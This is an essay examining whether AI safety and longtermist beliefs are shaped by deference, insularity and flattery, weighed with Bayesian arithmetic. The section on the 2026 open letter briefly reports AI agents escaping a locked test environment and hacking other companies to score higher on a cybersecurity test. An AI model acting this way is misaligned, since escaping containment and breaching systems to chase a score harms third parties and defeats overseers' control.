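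Ahmed and colleagues, in the journal *First Monday*, focus more on how people come to share the arguments than on the arguments themselves. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with common values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine four of its activities: building a community through web forums and career advice, forecasting AI, writing research papers, and running prize competitions.

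Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of her subject. She joins a student group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the community's forums, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In the evenings she reads safety papers on the forums. Much of her education, career advice and research has come from one network, and she can now carry its ideas into the industry. Ahmed and colleagues argue that recruitment and research support each other in this way, and that the community's influence on policy makes it important to understand how its moral convictions relate to its claims to knowledge.

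Even if all this is true, it does not show that the community's conclusions are less reliable. Economics and climate science also train newcomers, steer their careers and reward work that meets the discipline's standards. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately leave parallel communities out of their study, including researchers who focus on AI's present harms, so they cannot show that AI safety is unusually closed. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* raises the more specific worry that people concerned about existential risk, by building their own intellectual world outside the universities, escaped some of academia's faults but may have lost some of its strengths.

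If people in such a network take their estimates from the same few thinkers, a thousand researchers may have far fewer than a thousand independent opinions. Ben Garfinkel had this worry when he published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* on a web forum for effective altruists in 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who with Bostrom did most to develop and popularise the fear of misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours), had begun to write as though human extinction was virtually certain. Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, but still thought it might deserve more attention than any other existential risk. He argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had thought about the subject for a long time.

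Garfinkel's evidence was a series of confident predictions by Yudkowsky. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and he expected it to destroy humanity by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team would probably build an AI that surpassed humans by around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement, with little computing power, creating a machine that would soon transform the world. Garfinkel pointed out that progress in AI since then had depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.

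Garfinkel acknowledged that he had deliberately picked bad examples, and that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky, who had not asked anyone to defer to him. In the first reply, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that people who break new ground will always make mistakes that quieter people avoid. He thought that new ideas mattered more than exact probabilities, and that many people in effective altruism had moved towards Yudkowsky's view over the previous decade. But deference could partly explain this shift, so it is weak evidence that Yudkowsky was right. Garfinkel did not dispute that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but he did dispute that this made his probabilities reliable.

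Those probabilities can greatly affect which work seems worthwhile. One commenter considered the value of preventing pandemics that could end humanity. If AI has a 99.99 per cent chance of killing everyone anyway, a figure he had heard attributed to Yudkowsky second-hand, then preventing such a pandemic helps in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is below 50 per cent, the value of prevention falls by less than half. A donor who adopts the higher estimate could stop funding work on these pandemics because of one man's judgement.

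### Would a correct calculation be enough?

Even if the researchers have formed their beliefs well and their arithmetic is right, Cremer and Kemp would still ask why these researchers should decide which risks humanity takes. A surgeon may be right that an operation is a patient's best chance, but still needs the patient's permission. Decisions about advanced AI or worldwide surveillance affect people who never agreed to them and who may have good reasons to weigh the dangers differently. Someone who wants to overcome the limits of human biology, for example, may regard slower technological progress as a serious loss, while her neighbour may welcome it. On this argument, a correct calculation lets the researchers inform the public but does not entitle them to act on its behalf.

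Some proposed remedies would also give rulers great power. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considered how civilisation could survive a technology that let almost anyone destroy it. One of his answers was to monitor everybody constantly with devices he called "freedom tags". He described this as a response to a hypothetical situation, and it would be unfair to treat it as a plan for the present. Cremer and Kemp reply that he published it in a policy journal, with a list of policy implications, and that an aspiring dictator could easily use it. They note that the threat of nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack.

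An obvious answer to this objection is that researchers do not govern. They publish arguments, which governments can ignore. Cremer and Kemp anticipated this answer and pointed to the field's growing and deliberate influence: a report by the UN Secretary-General had mentioned existential risks, Boris Johnson had cited Ord as prime minister, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was passing researchers' advice to the British government. But these are examples of persuasion. Johnson could disregard Ord, and voters could remove Johnson. Environmental charities and business lobbies seek the same kind of influence, often with private money, so if this is illegitimate, much of ordinary politics is too. The objection has more force against people whose decisions no elected official reviews. A foundation can decide which dangers have any researchers, and an AI company can decide how much risk to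 accept before it releases a model.

Work on neglected problems also tends to begin with a few people who have no mandate. Nobody elected the 12 men who formed a committee against the slave trade in London in 1787, and the people enslaved could not vote for them. If researchers needed public approval before they studied a danger, the public might never hear of it. This is a good defence of starting the work, but it does not show that the same people should decide what happens next, and the abolitionists themselves took their case to Parliament.

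Longtermists have also called for wider participation. Ord proposes that humanity should first reduce existential risk to a very low level and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient public discussion of what it wants its future to be. Cremer and Kemp think the order is wrong, because reaching safety requires decisions about which technologies to stop and which freedoms to give up, and people cannot make those decisions without some idea of which futures are worth protecting. Ord could answer that nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction, so humanity can start there and leave the rest open. Cremer and Kemp largely concede the point for extinction, but not for stagnation or a permanent collapse of industrial society, on which people's values differ much more.

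Cremer and Kemp propose that citizens' assemblies examine recommendations before governments adopt them, and that the field recruit people with more varied beliefs. They expect this to make decisions better as well as fairer. They cite Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed in mathematical models and simulations that a diverse group of problem-solvers can beat a less diverse group whose members are individually more accurate. The result depends on the conditions in the model, which are very different from those of forecasting a technology that does not yet exist. Cremer and Kemp have better evidence that the public would restrain dangerous policies. Voters have reason to reject policies that could kill many of them, and surveys have found little support for using nuclear weapons.

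Democratic checks protect the people who can vote. People in the far future cannot, and living citizens might reasonably decide to spend very little on them. Citizens and longtermists have strong reasons to agree about threats that could kill everyone alive. They are likely to disagree about policies that demand large sacrifices from the living and mostly benefit people who do not yet exist. Strong longtermism also differs most from ordinary concern about disasters in these cases. A democrat would say that longtermists must then persuade the public or accept defeat. A longtermist may reply that a vote among the living leaves out nearly everyone affected, but she still needs to explain who made her the representative of future people.

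### The 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). A copy of the list that the programmer akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. In a post of 2 August, Willison (2026) gave the number as 1,324 and mentioned that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence had signed. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter as companies.

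There were more signatures than people McAleese had counted in total the year before. The two numbers measure different things, since many of the signatories may build AI systems rather than study how to make them safe. But the people who think AI might need slowing down are no longer just a small group of outside researchers and their donors. Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had also signed.

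Events had also made the danger easier to take seriously. The week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading supporter of rapid progress, later said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare. Cremer and Kemp had complained in 2021 that fears about AI depended on speculation about systems nobody had built. OpenAI's agents had been built, although hacking companies is still very far from causing human extinction.

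A person can support the letter without being a longtermist, since fear for people already alive is reason enough to want the option of slowing down. Other warnings from the same month were about different dangers. *We Must Act Now*, a statement by more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates, was about AI's economic consequences, as CMS's *'We Must Act Now'* (2026) reports. A signatory worried about mass unemployment need not accept anything in Greaves and MacAskill's paper. Widespread concern about AI is therefore poor evidence that longtermism is popular, and an argument against longtermism does not refute most people's reasons for concern.

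The letter also does not prove that these people reached their views independently. Ahmed and colleagues had already observed that members of the AI safety community were spread throughout the technology industry, so some signatures may come from people who learned to worry on the same forums, though the total does not show how many. Expert agreement about a danger also does not settle who has the right to decide what to do about it.

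The letter does better on that question because its signatories ask a government to act instead of claiming the decision for themselves. They also ask for the ability to slow development, an option that Cremer and Kemp accused the field of dismissing. Yet the companies still control the models, and the letter is addressed to only one government. Most of the people advanced AI would affect live outside the United States and cannot vote in its elections. An international agreement might give their governments a say, if the United States and the other countries that build AI chose to negotiate one.

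## Does the view flatter the people who hold it?

Since before the word "longtermism" existed, critics have doubted the modesty of people who hold the view. But even if every longtermist were perfectly modest, there would still be the question of who should decide which risks humanity takes.

In August 2010 a pseudonymous contributor to the web forum where Yudkowsky published many of his essays considered whether people who worried about extinction should give money to Yudkowsky's research organisation, the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He believed that people evolved to seek status and feel good when they think highly of themselves, so they fit new evidence into whatever story makes them look best. He included himself, because for a time at high school he had believed that God intended him to save the human race. He suggested that people make self-doubt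 part of their self-image, so that if they had to accept an unwelcome fact about themselves, they could at least feel proud of having faced it. Yudkowsky had given the opposite advice in an earlier essay, because he thought that people who take pride in confessing their biases may become reluctant to correct them.

The critic suspected Yudkowsky of believing that he was the most important person in history. He argued that the modern world is too complicated for anyone to have good reason to believe this of himself unless he has already done something that visibly and decisively changes humanity's fate. He had little evidence that Yudkowsky believed it. Another reader had interpreted some of Yudkowsky's remarks this way, and Yudkowsky had not responded to an invitation to deny it. When someone mentioned an essay in which Yudkowsky doubted his own abilities, the critic wrote that he was now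 much less confident. Yudkowsky replied that people should judge claims about AI on the evidence, whatever those claims implied about him. In February 2014 the critic added a note to his post saying that he would now frame it differently, because it had been needlessly negative, and that its criticisms did not apply to the institute as it then was.

Even if the critic had been right about Yudkowsky, he would have shown little about anyone else. Few of the 1,100 people in McAleese's count can imagine that they are the most important person in history, but many more can believe that they belong to the most important profession in history. Later critics have usually had something like the second belief in mind.

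### The charge against researchers

In the summer of 2015, Dylan Matthews, a journalist sympathetic to effective altruism, attended a conference of the movement at Google's offices in California and described it in Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). One organiser told the audience that everyone in the room was trying to work out how to save the world. Matthews admired effective altruists' work on poverty and factory farming, but he found the movement very white, very male and full of technology workers, and thought its ideas increasingly reflected its members' "class position and interests". He wrote, admitting that he might be overgeneralising, that computer science majors had convinced one another that the best way to save the world was to do computer science research. Several people at the conference told him that global poverty was a "rounding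 error" by comparison.

The blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) quotes Matthews on the reply he often heard at the conference. People told him that even a tiny chance of reducing the risk from AI mattered more than poverty, because 10⁵² future lives were at stake. Matthews answered that you could use this logic to defend just about anything.

The philosopher Amia Srinivasan explained how such an argument could serve the people who use it in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, published that September. It was a review of *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's introduction to effective altruism, which she liked enough that halfway through she set up a regular donation to a charity it recommends. But she thought that the less certain the figures in a calculation are, the easier it is to reach the answer one wants. MacAskill had helped an Oxford student decide whether to go into politics.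 He estimated that a student like her had a one in thirty chance of becoming a member of Parliament and that her attempt had an expected value of £8 million, which was enough to recommend it. Srinivasan doubted that he would have given the same encouragement to a student who wanted to become an anti-capitalist revolutionary.

She was not surprised that the movement was popular in Silicon Valley once its members had concluded that AI research needed more money. "Who doesn't want to believe that their work is of overwhelming humanitarian significance?" she asked. The question is rhetorical, and she offered no evidence about anyone's motives. Her point about uncertain figures is stronger, because it explains how vanity could influence a calculation whose steps all look impersonal.

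Effective altruists took both critics seriously. *Effective altruism is a big tent*, a reply to Matthews, called his article well worth reading, and *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better* called Srinivasan's review some of the most thoughtful criticism from outside the movement for some time. People who believed something mainly out of vanity would probably have been less welcoming. But people who are proud of being open-minded can enjoy receiving criticism without changing their minds. Yudkowsky had a similar worry about confessing biases.

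### The charge against donors

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2023) is more concerned with the donors. After Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt, many journalists accused longtermists of enriching their movement by indulging their donors' fantasies about themselves and not asking where the money came from. Crary thinks this criticism is correct but incomplete. She argues that longtermists do not examine the economic system that made their donors rich, which lets a donor believe that his success has singled him out to save the world when he is complicit in that system's injustices. She grants that many longtermists, including donors, are sincere, but does not think this excuses the movement.

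Crary's most prominent example is Bankman-Fried. In 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student, MacAskill advised him to earn a lot of money and give it away. Ten years later, Bankman-Fried's fund had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which MacAskill advised. Crary also cites a profile titled "Sam Bankman-Fried has a Savior Complex – and Maybe You Should Too", published less than two months before FTX's bankruptcy by Sequoia, a venture capital firm that had invested in the company. The profile shows how admirers could praise a longtermist donor, but not what he thought of himself or why he gave.

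Matthews suggests that researchers believe the argument because it suits them, whereas Crary suggests that the movement grew because it suited the rich. (Srinivasan had similarly attributed the success of effective altruism in general partly to the comfort it gives people who enjoy the status quo.) A philosopher who accepted longtermism for purely intellectual reasons might still owe her job to a donor who liked what it implied about him. The donor's vanity would then affect which ideas get money and attention, but not why any researcher believes them.

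Other kinds of philanthropy flatter donors too, and a donor who mainly wants admiration has easier ways to get it. A hospital can name a wing after him and its patients can thank him, but if he funds work on existential risk, nobody will ever be able to tell him whether his money prevented an extinction. He may still choose that work because it gives him a larger role, even if the role is less visible.

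These critics do not all have the same kind of flattery in mind. A longtermist might enjoy thinking that her group is important or unusually intelligent, that the world needs the skills she already has, or that she can stop worrying about her other duties. Evidence about one kind of flattery may not apply to the others.

No study seems to test the charge directly. A good one might give two groups the same argument for reducing the risk of extinction, but tell one group that people with their skills are best placed to help and the other that only people with very different skills can help. If the first group were much more willing to accept the argument, that would be evidence of flattery. The available evidence consists of surveys designed for other purposes and the recollections of people in the movement.

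### Importance

In *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves*, a reply to Matthews, the effective altruist Robert Wiblin (2015) argued that people who come to think AI may destroy everything they care about are more likely to despair than to feel like heroes. He recalled that in the early days nobody knew how to solve the problem or whether a solution existed, and that most of those who worried about it, himself included, did not think they were qualified to try. Many became anxious and despondent.

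Wiblin's reply is a good defence of the people he describes, who did not think they had any part to play and so had no reason to feel important. It is a weaker defence of the ones who later took jobs in the field and now believe they can help. A belief can both frighten and flatter the person who holds it, just as the only doctor in a town with plague may be terrified and still feel indispensable.

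Those researchers do not seem especially sure of success. In 2024 AE Studio, a company that does some research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 other effective altruists. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that the researchers generally thought current work was not on track to solve alignment, although they were more hopeful about significant progress than they expected one another to be. Someone who expects to fail can still feel important, but she does not get the comfort of thinking she will save the world.

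Wiblin also pointed out that nearly everyone he knew who was especially worried about AI had previously expected to do a lot of good in some other way, such as by reducing poverty or the suffering of animals on factory farms, so they did not need AI to give them a purpose. This counts against the simplest version of the charge, but switching to AI also offered them a far larger impact. In the earlier example, someone who stops donating to bednets and becomes one of the 1,000 researchers goes from saving about 80 lives to saving ten billion in expectation. She also becomes harder to replace. Srinivasan observes that effective altruists care about how much good people do, not who does it. Anyone's $5,000 will buy the same bednets, but a researcher can believe that she in particular is needed.

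If longtermism made people feel important, they might also be happier for it. Sleegers and Moss, in *EA Survey 2022*, asked effective altruists how their experience of the movement had affected their mental health. About 37 per cent said their mental health had improved, 36 per cent said it had stayed the same, and 16 per cent said it had got worse. Wise, Low and Darnell (2025), in *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, report that the answers did not differ significantly between supporters of longtermist causes and supporters of causes with nearer benefits. This is some evidence against the claim that longtermism mainly makes people feel important, since its supporters should then have gained more than the others. It is also some evidence against the claim that longtermism mainly makes people despair, since its supporters should then have gained less. But the two effects might have cancelled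 out, and the survey asked about effective altruism as a whole, not about self-worth. Many of the people the movement had made miserable had also probably left before the survey.

There is even less evidence about burnout. *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* covers 352 people, among whom depression and anxiety were the most common problems, but the survey was meant to learn about struggling members, not to count them. *EA Mental Health Survey Results and Analysis* describes an earlier survey of 303 people, in which more involvement went with slightly better mental health, though the link was not statistically significant. Wise and colleagues know of no comparison between effective altruists and similar people outside the movement. They think that a sense of purpose usually does people good and that high-stakes work can be a heavy burden, so they expect some longtermists to thrive on the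 belief and others to suffer from it. They also warn that growing concern about existential risk may have changed things since 2022. Rethink Wellbeing's *EA Mental Health & Productivity Survey 2026* (2026) may show whether it has, but it is unlikely to explain why anyone became a longtermist.

### Intelligence

Longtermism might also appeal to people who are proud of being clever. Someone who expects a machine to transform the world simply by being more intelligent than we are must believe that intelligence is extraordinarily powerful, which is a pleasant belief for people who think they have a lot of it. The arguments are also difficult and lead to conclusions that most people reject, so a person may feel that accepting them shows unusual ability. Crary complains that philosophers of population ethics, who study how to value outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, habitually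 insist that their subject is hard.

AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers gives this idea some support. When asked to describe a typical member of their field, the researchers mentioned high intelligence, mathematical ability, excellent reasoning habits, ambition and altruism. They also thought that others saw them as less experienced, and sometimes less realistic, than scientists in neighbouring fields. A language model summarised these answers, so the summary may not reflect how often people made each point.

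The other effective altruists in the survey overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how much their community valued high intelligence, and underestimated how much it valued hard work, collaboration and getting on with people. Many members may therefore be trying to impress a community that cares less about cleverness than they think. But none of this shows that pride in their intelligence led them to longtermism. Mathematicians and chess players are often proud of their intelligence too, and some of longtermism's critics make arguments as difficult as those of its defenders.

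### Skills, pay and status

Matthews's remark about computer science majors was mainly about their skills. Wiblin answered that it got the history wrong. The first people to worry about AI were more often mathematicians, philosophers and researchers who worked across several fields, he said, and computer scientists had been slower to come round than people in related subjects. Wiblin himself had been studying genetics and economics. He was relying on memory and gave no figures, but he knew the early community much better than Matthews did. (He also argued that the charge would prove nothing even if its facts were right.)

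A commenter under his post agreed about the history and suggested that Matthews should have written "math and philosophy". With that correction, the charge would no longer apply to computer scientists, but it would still apply to philosophers. The Future of Humanity Institute was part of Oxford's philosophy faculty, and philosophers who conclude that the world urgently needs more philosophy are in no better position than programmers who conclude that it needs more programming.

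Another commenter read Matthews more charitably. On this reading, he may have been objecting to computer scientists' belief that the solution was more computer science, rather than to their belief that AI was dangerous. The solution might have been political lobbying or a change in society's attitude to AI. The commenter also suggested replies to this objection, including that people often do best to work on what they know and that this problem may be more technical than most. Crary has a similar suspicion about the choice of problem. She cannot see why Ord and MacAskill treat AI as more urgent than climate change, unless it is because AI looks like a danger they can address with the tools they already have.

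This is harder to say of the field today. Nearly half of the people in McAleese's count work on policy, governance or advocacy. Many alignment researchers also see a need for skills other than their own. In AE Studio's survey, more than 60 per cent of them supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically, which is a task for governments and companies, and more than 55 per cent wanted their field to draw on more disciplines.

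The commenters under Wiblin's post also thought that Matthews had misunderstood the incentives. In 2015 the best-paid jobs in computer science were at ordinary companies, so a programmer who wanted wealth and glory would have done better to believe in "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the income. Believing in AI safety research would have meant working for a charity's or a university's salary. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) supports their argument, putting the annual budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each.

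This argument was good in 2015 but is much worse now. In *How effective altruism went from a niche movement*, Matthews wrote that by 2022 a small group of people who donated modest incomes had become a "multi-billion-dollar complex". Guggenheim reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were about to become extremely rich, so a safety researcher at either company may not have to choose between wealth and saving the world. She may still give up some money if she could earn more by building AI models for the same employer. Most of the people McAleese counted work elsewhere, probably for less, though he did not record their salaries.

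Money that arrived later cannot explain why people believed the argument in 2010. It might explain why some newcomers believe it, or why some early believers have not reconsidered. That makes it more reasonable to suspect that pay influenced someone who joined an AI company last year than that it influenced Wiblin, who was worried when there were hardly any jobs in the field.

People can also gain status within the movement. About 25 per cent of the effective altruists in AE Studio's survey agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, but they predicted that more than 40 per cent would. A newcomer who makes the same mistake may think that supporting longtermism will win the group's respect. In the comments on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a researcher from Rethink Priorities, which runs the larger EA Survey, disputed that the movement has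 little enthusiasm for longtermism. In the EA Survey, the most engaged members, including more than 500 who worked for effective altruist organisations, gave AI and biosecurity the highest priority, while less engaged members cared more about poverty.

If so, the newcomer is right about the people who hire and fund others, even if she is wrong about the rest. Sleegers and Moss found that effective altruists who put more weight on longtermist causes are also somewhat more satisfied with the community, with a correlation of 0.25. Status could explain both results. But people who already accept longtermism may become more involved because the movement offers them the work they want to do, and people tend to like a community that shares their priorities.

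### Excuses

Srinivasan accuses effective altruists of asking too little of people. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer compared spending money on luxuries, when it could help people in poor countries, to letting a child drown to keep one's clothes clean. If the comparison is fair, even a trip to the cinema may be hard to justify. Effective altruists encourage people to start by giving away a tenth of their income, and MacAskill thinks it is fine for people who give a lot to live comfortably. Srinivasan objects that this turns Singer's accusation into an attractive investment. She adds that effective altruists say they are committed to doing the most good they can, but have not explained why they may stop at a tenth.

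Longtermism could excuse people from more than this. Someone who thinks her research outweighs anything else she could do might decide she need not give to famine relief at all. Wise and colleagues list a mild form of this among the possible benefits of effective altruism. They guess that deciding which causes matter most can give people "permission to not work on some things", so that someone who used to worry about her carbon emissions may worry less. This may well be good for her, but Crary would find it less reassuring, since she accuses longtermists of neglecting the people whom climate change is already killing.

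Some longtermists have plainly not used the view as an excuse. As graduate students, MacAskill and Ord pledged to give away whatever they earned above £20,000 and £18,000 a year respectively. They did this out of concern about poverty, before longtermism had a name, but it suggests they probably weren't looking for a way to avoid giving.

The arithmetic is also a bad excuse for an easy life. A typical working life lasts about 80,000 hours, hence the name of 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that MacAskill set up. If a researcher saves ten billion lives in expectation over her career, she loses 125,000 of them with each hour she wastes. Even on Thorstad's figure of 50,000 lives, she loses more than half a life an hour. She may need rest to work well, but someone who took these numbers seriously would find it hard to enjoy a weekend. Wise and colleagues mention "impact obsession", the feeling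 that one never does enough good, as one way the movement can harm people.

Donors have an easier time, because the rich can give away money they will never miss without having to ask what each of their afternoons is worth. They may also come to feel that the good their fortune will do makes up for the way they acquired it. This excuse worries Crary most. She thinks it is available even to donors who have never broken a law, which is why she calls the suspicions of fraud against Bankman-Fried a sideshow. She bases this worry on what longtermists write and whom they attract, not on anything donors have said about themselves. Someone could ask donors whether they feel this way, but few would be likely to admit it.

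## If a belief flatters its holders, is it less likely to be true?

A flattering belief can be true. The chemist August Kekulé said that he first saw the ring structure of benzene in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are a bad way to learn chemistry, but chemists confirmed by experiment that benzene does have a ring structure. Someone who rejected the structure because it came from a daydream would be committing the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin. Jong and Visala, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*, describe this as confusing how people come to hold a belief with what justifies it.

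The origin of a belief still matters when the believer has no other evidence for it. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. Napoleon did lose, but someone who discovers that her belief came from the pill should stop relying on that belief until she has checked a history book, because the pill would have given her the same belief if he had won. Critics who make the flattery charge think that the wish to be important, like the pill, produces belief whether or not the belief is true.

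According to Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, arguments of this kind all move from what explains a belief to a lower opinion of its standing. The best-known ones are about evolution. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, gives their form roughly as "you only believe this because you evolved to, so you are not justified in believing it". Replacing "because you evolved to" with "because it makes you important" gives the flattery charge.

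Philosophers disagree about the general principle behind these arguments. Koon (2021), in *The epistemology of evolutionary debunking*, notes that the principles that Joyce and Sharon Street relied on have met serious challenges. A critic can avoid much of this dispute by using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. She only has to estimate how likely people would be to hold the belief if it were true and how likely if it were false, without saying which causes disqualify a belief.

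### What an endorsement is worth

Suppose a reader who knows little about AI thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it seriously threatens human survival. She then learns that the people who study the question say it does. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel thinks it reasonable for someone in her position to defer to them to some extent.

A 20 per cent chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. To apply Bayes' rule, she multiplies these odds by the probability that the group would endorse the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that the group would endorse it if it were false. If she thinks these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, the endorsement triples the odds:

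0.25 × 0.9/0.3 = 0.75,

which is a probability of about 43 per cent.

Now suppose she decides that the claim is so flattering that the group would probably have endorsed it even if it were false, and she raises the 0.3 to 0.8. The endorsement then multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and her probability is 22 per cent.

So if she had already trusted the group, finding out about the flattery should lower her estimate that the claim is true from 43 to 22 per cent. It should not fall below the 20 per cent she started with, because she has lost most of a reason to believe the claim but has not gained a reason to disbelieve it. The estimate would fall below 20 per cent only if the group were more inclined to endorse the claim when it was false. Jong and Visala consider debunking arguments of this sort about religion, which suppose that whatever produces religious belief tends to produce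 false beliefs. Vanity does not usually work this way, since a researcher can enjoy feeling important whether or not the danger is real.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for longtermists. If flattery raised the 0.3 only to 0.5, the endorsement would still multiply the odds by 1.8. Ten independent endorsements that each multiplied the odds by 1.125 would together multiply them by about 3.2, but people who read the same books and are flattered by the same conclusion do not endorse it independently, so their combined endorsement is weaker evidence.

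None of this affects an argument that the reader can check for herself. The results of Thorstad's simplest model follow from his assumptions, whoever derives them. Once she has checked the steps, other people's endorsement adds almost no evidence, so it hardly matters whether the conclusion flatters them.

Much of the case for work on existential risk is hard to check. Anyone can confirm Greaves and MacAskill's multiplication, but their estimate of how much AI safety spending achieves is a judgement, and most readers can only decide whether to trust it. Whether a belief flatters its holders matters most for judgements like this. Flattery may also affect which arguments people hear, because those who like a conclusion tend to look harder for reasons to believe it than to doubt it. A reader could find ten of their arguments sound and still have a one-sided impression.

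The charge also works better against estimates of fact than against moral principles. Kahane, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), points out that debunking arguments in ethics presuppose objective moral truths, since otherwise a biased person would have nothing to get wrong. This difficulty arises for the claim that it is good for more happy people to exist, but not for estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction.

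### Whose concern should count?

Wiblin argues that even if Matthews had been right that computer science majors were the people most worried about AI, this would have been no reason to worry less. If chefs, musicians and magazine copy editors were the worried ones instead, he says, nobody could accuse them of self-interest, but their concern would be less persuasive because they know little about AI. Many people had earlier treated computer scientists' lack of concern as a good reason not to worry. Wiblin says that if a critic dismisses experts as biased and outsiders as ignorant, her view has become "unresponsive to anyone else's judgement".

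This is a good reply to a critic who gives experts no weight. But a critic can consistently give little weight to both flattered experts and ignorant outsiders, and still listen to experts who have something to lose if the claim is true. The table uses invented figures for each group to show what the reader should think after hearing from that group alone.

| Who endorses the claim | Chance they would if it is true | Chance they would if it is false | Odds multiplied by | The reader's 20% becomes |
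|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with no stake | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 43% |
| Experts whom it flatters | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 22% |
| Outsiders who know little about it | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 20% |
| Experts with something to lose | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 67% |

The claim is unwelcome to experts with something to lose, so they are slow to endorse it even when it is true. When they do, their endorsement is better evidence than anyone else's in the table.

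Some people warn about AI against their own interests. A commenter under Wiblin's post thought that publicising the dangers of AI was against the interests of many people in the technology industry. More recently, in July 2026, AI company employees asked for the ability to slow AI development, though many of them could lose money if it slowed. They are an imperfect example, because saying that your product might endanger the world also implies that it is very powerful, and a slowdown could protect the leading companies from new competitors. Still, a reader who discounts what safety researchers say about AI should probably discount these employees less.

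Wiblin also compares AI researchers to nuclear physicists. He bets that the first people to warn about nuclear weapons were close to the relevant physics, because nobody else could have known about the danger, and he doesn't think this would have been a good reason to doubt them. A participant in the discussion of *Large epistemological concerns I should maybe have about EA* makes a less flattering comparison to prophets of doom, who have spent more time than anyone else thinking about when the world will end but aren't the best people to ask just because of that.

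Physicists could split atoms in a laboratory, and their theories had a record of successful predictions, so the public had reasons to trust them besides the time they had spent on the subject. AI researchers have some evidence of this kind, but less. They can run experiments on existing systems, but they have to guess how much more capable ones will behave. Another commenter under Wiblin's post observed that researchers in every field tend to think it has great significance. Their saying so doesn't suggest that they are wrong, but it isn't strong evidence that they are right.

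### May anyone conclude that she is saving the world?

*The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010), by a pseudonymous critic, made a stricter version of the charge against Yudkowsky. It held that nobody can reasonably think himself the most important person in history before he has visibly changed humanity's fate. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked whether this meant that no one was ever allowed to believe they were saving the world.

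One commenter replied that some people had been critical to saving the world, such as Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. But he thought nobody could reasonably believe this about herself based on a long chain of intuitions, decades before anything had happened. To think that she was saving the world by building safe AI, she would have to believe that she was critical to a project with a significant chance of success, that there was little hope of safe AI without the project, and that the world was doomed without safe AI. Even if these claims were independent and each had a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be only 73 per cent. The commenter's own upper limit for that chance was about 5 per cent.

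Yudkowsky answered that he certainly did not put it as high as 70 per cent. He objected to ruling out conclusions because of the psychology of people who reach them, and then using this to settle questions about AI. He gave the example of reflective decision theory, here the study of how an AI that can modify itself should make decisions. Yudkowsky thought that the theory was essential to safe AI and that practically nobody else was working on it. Knowing both would mean knowing that his own work was extraordinarily important. The critic's principle says nobody can know this about himself, so someone who knew that practically nobody else was working on the theory could not also know that it was essential. But whether the theory is essential depends on how AI works, which Yudkowsky's modesty does not affect.

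This refutes the principle as an absolute rule. Another reply in the thread restated it as a claim about probability, and the critic agreed that this was what he had meant. Many people who have not visibly changed the world believe they are among the most important people in it, and nearly all of them are wrong. If only one in a million is right, someone who believes this about herself might still have enough evidence, but it would have to multiply the odds by about a million just to give her an even chance of being right.

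A commenter who claimed a smaller role in the same project observed that most of the premises, such as that the world is in danger and that safe AI is possible and would help, are not about the person. Only the premise that her work contributes to safe AI is about her. This is correct, but vanity can also make her too ready to believe the other premises, because someone who wants to matter can exaggerate the danger as easily as her talent. If people who reason that they are important are usually wrong, her reasoning probably contains a mistake, even if nobody has found it yet.

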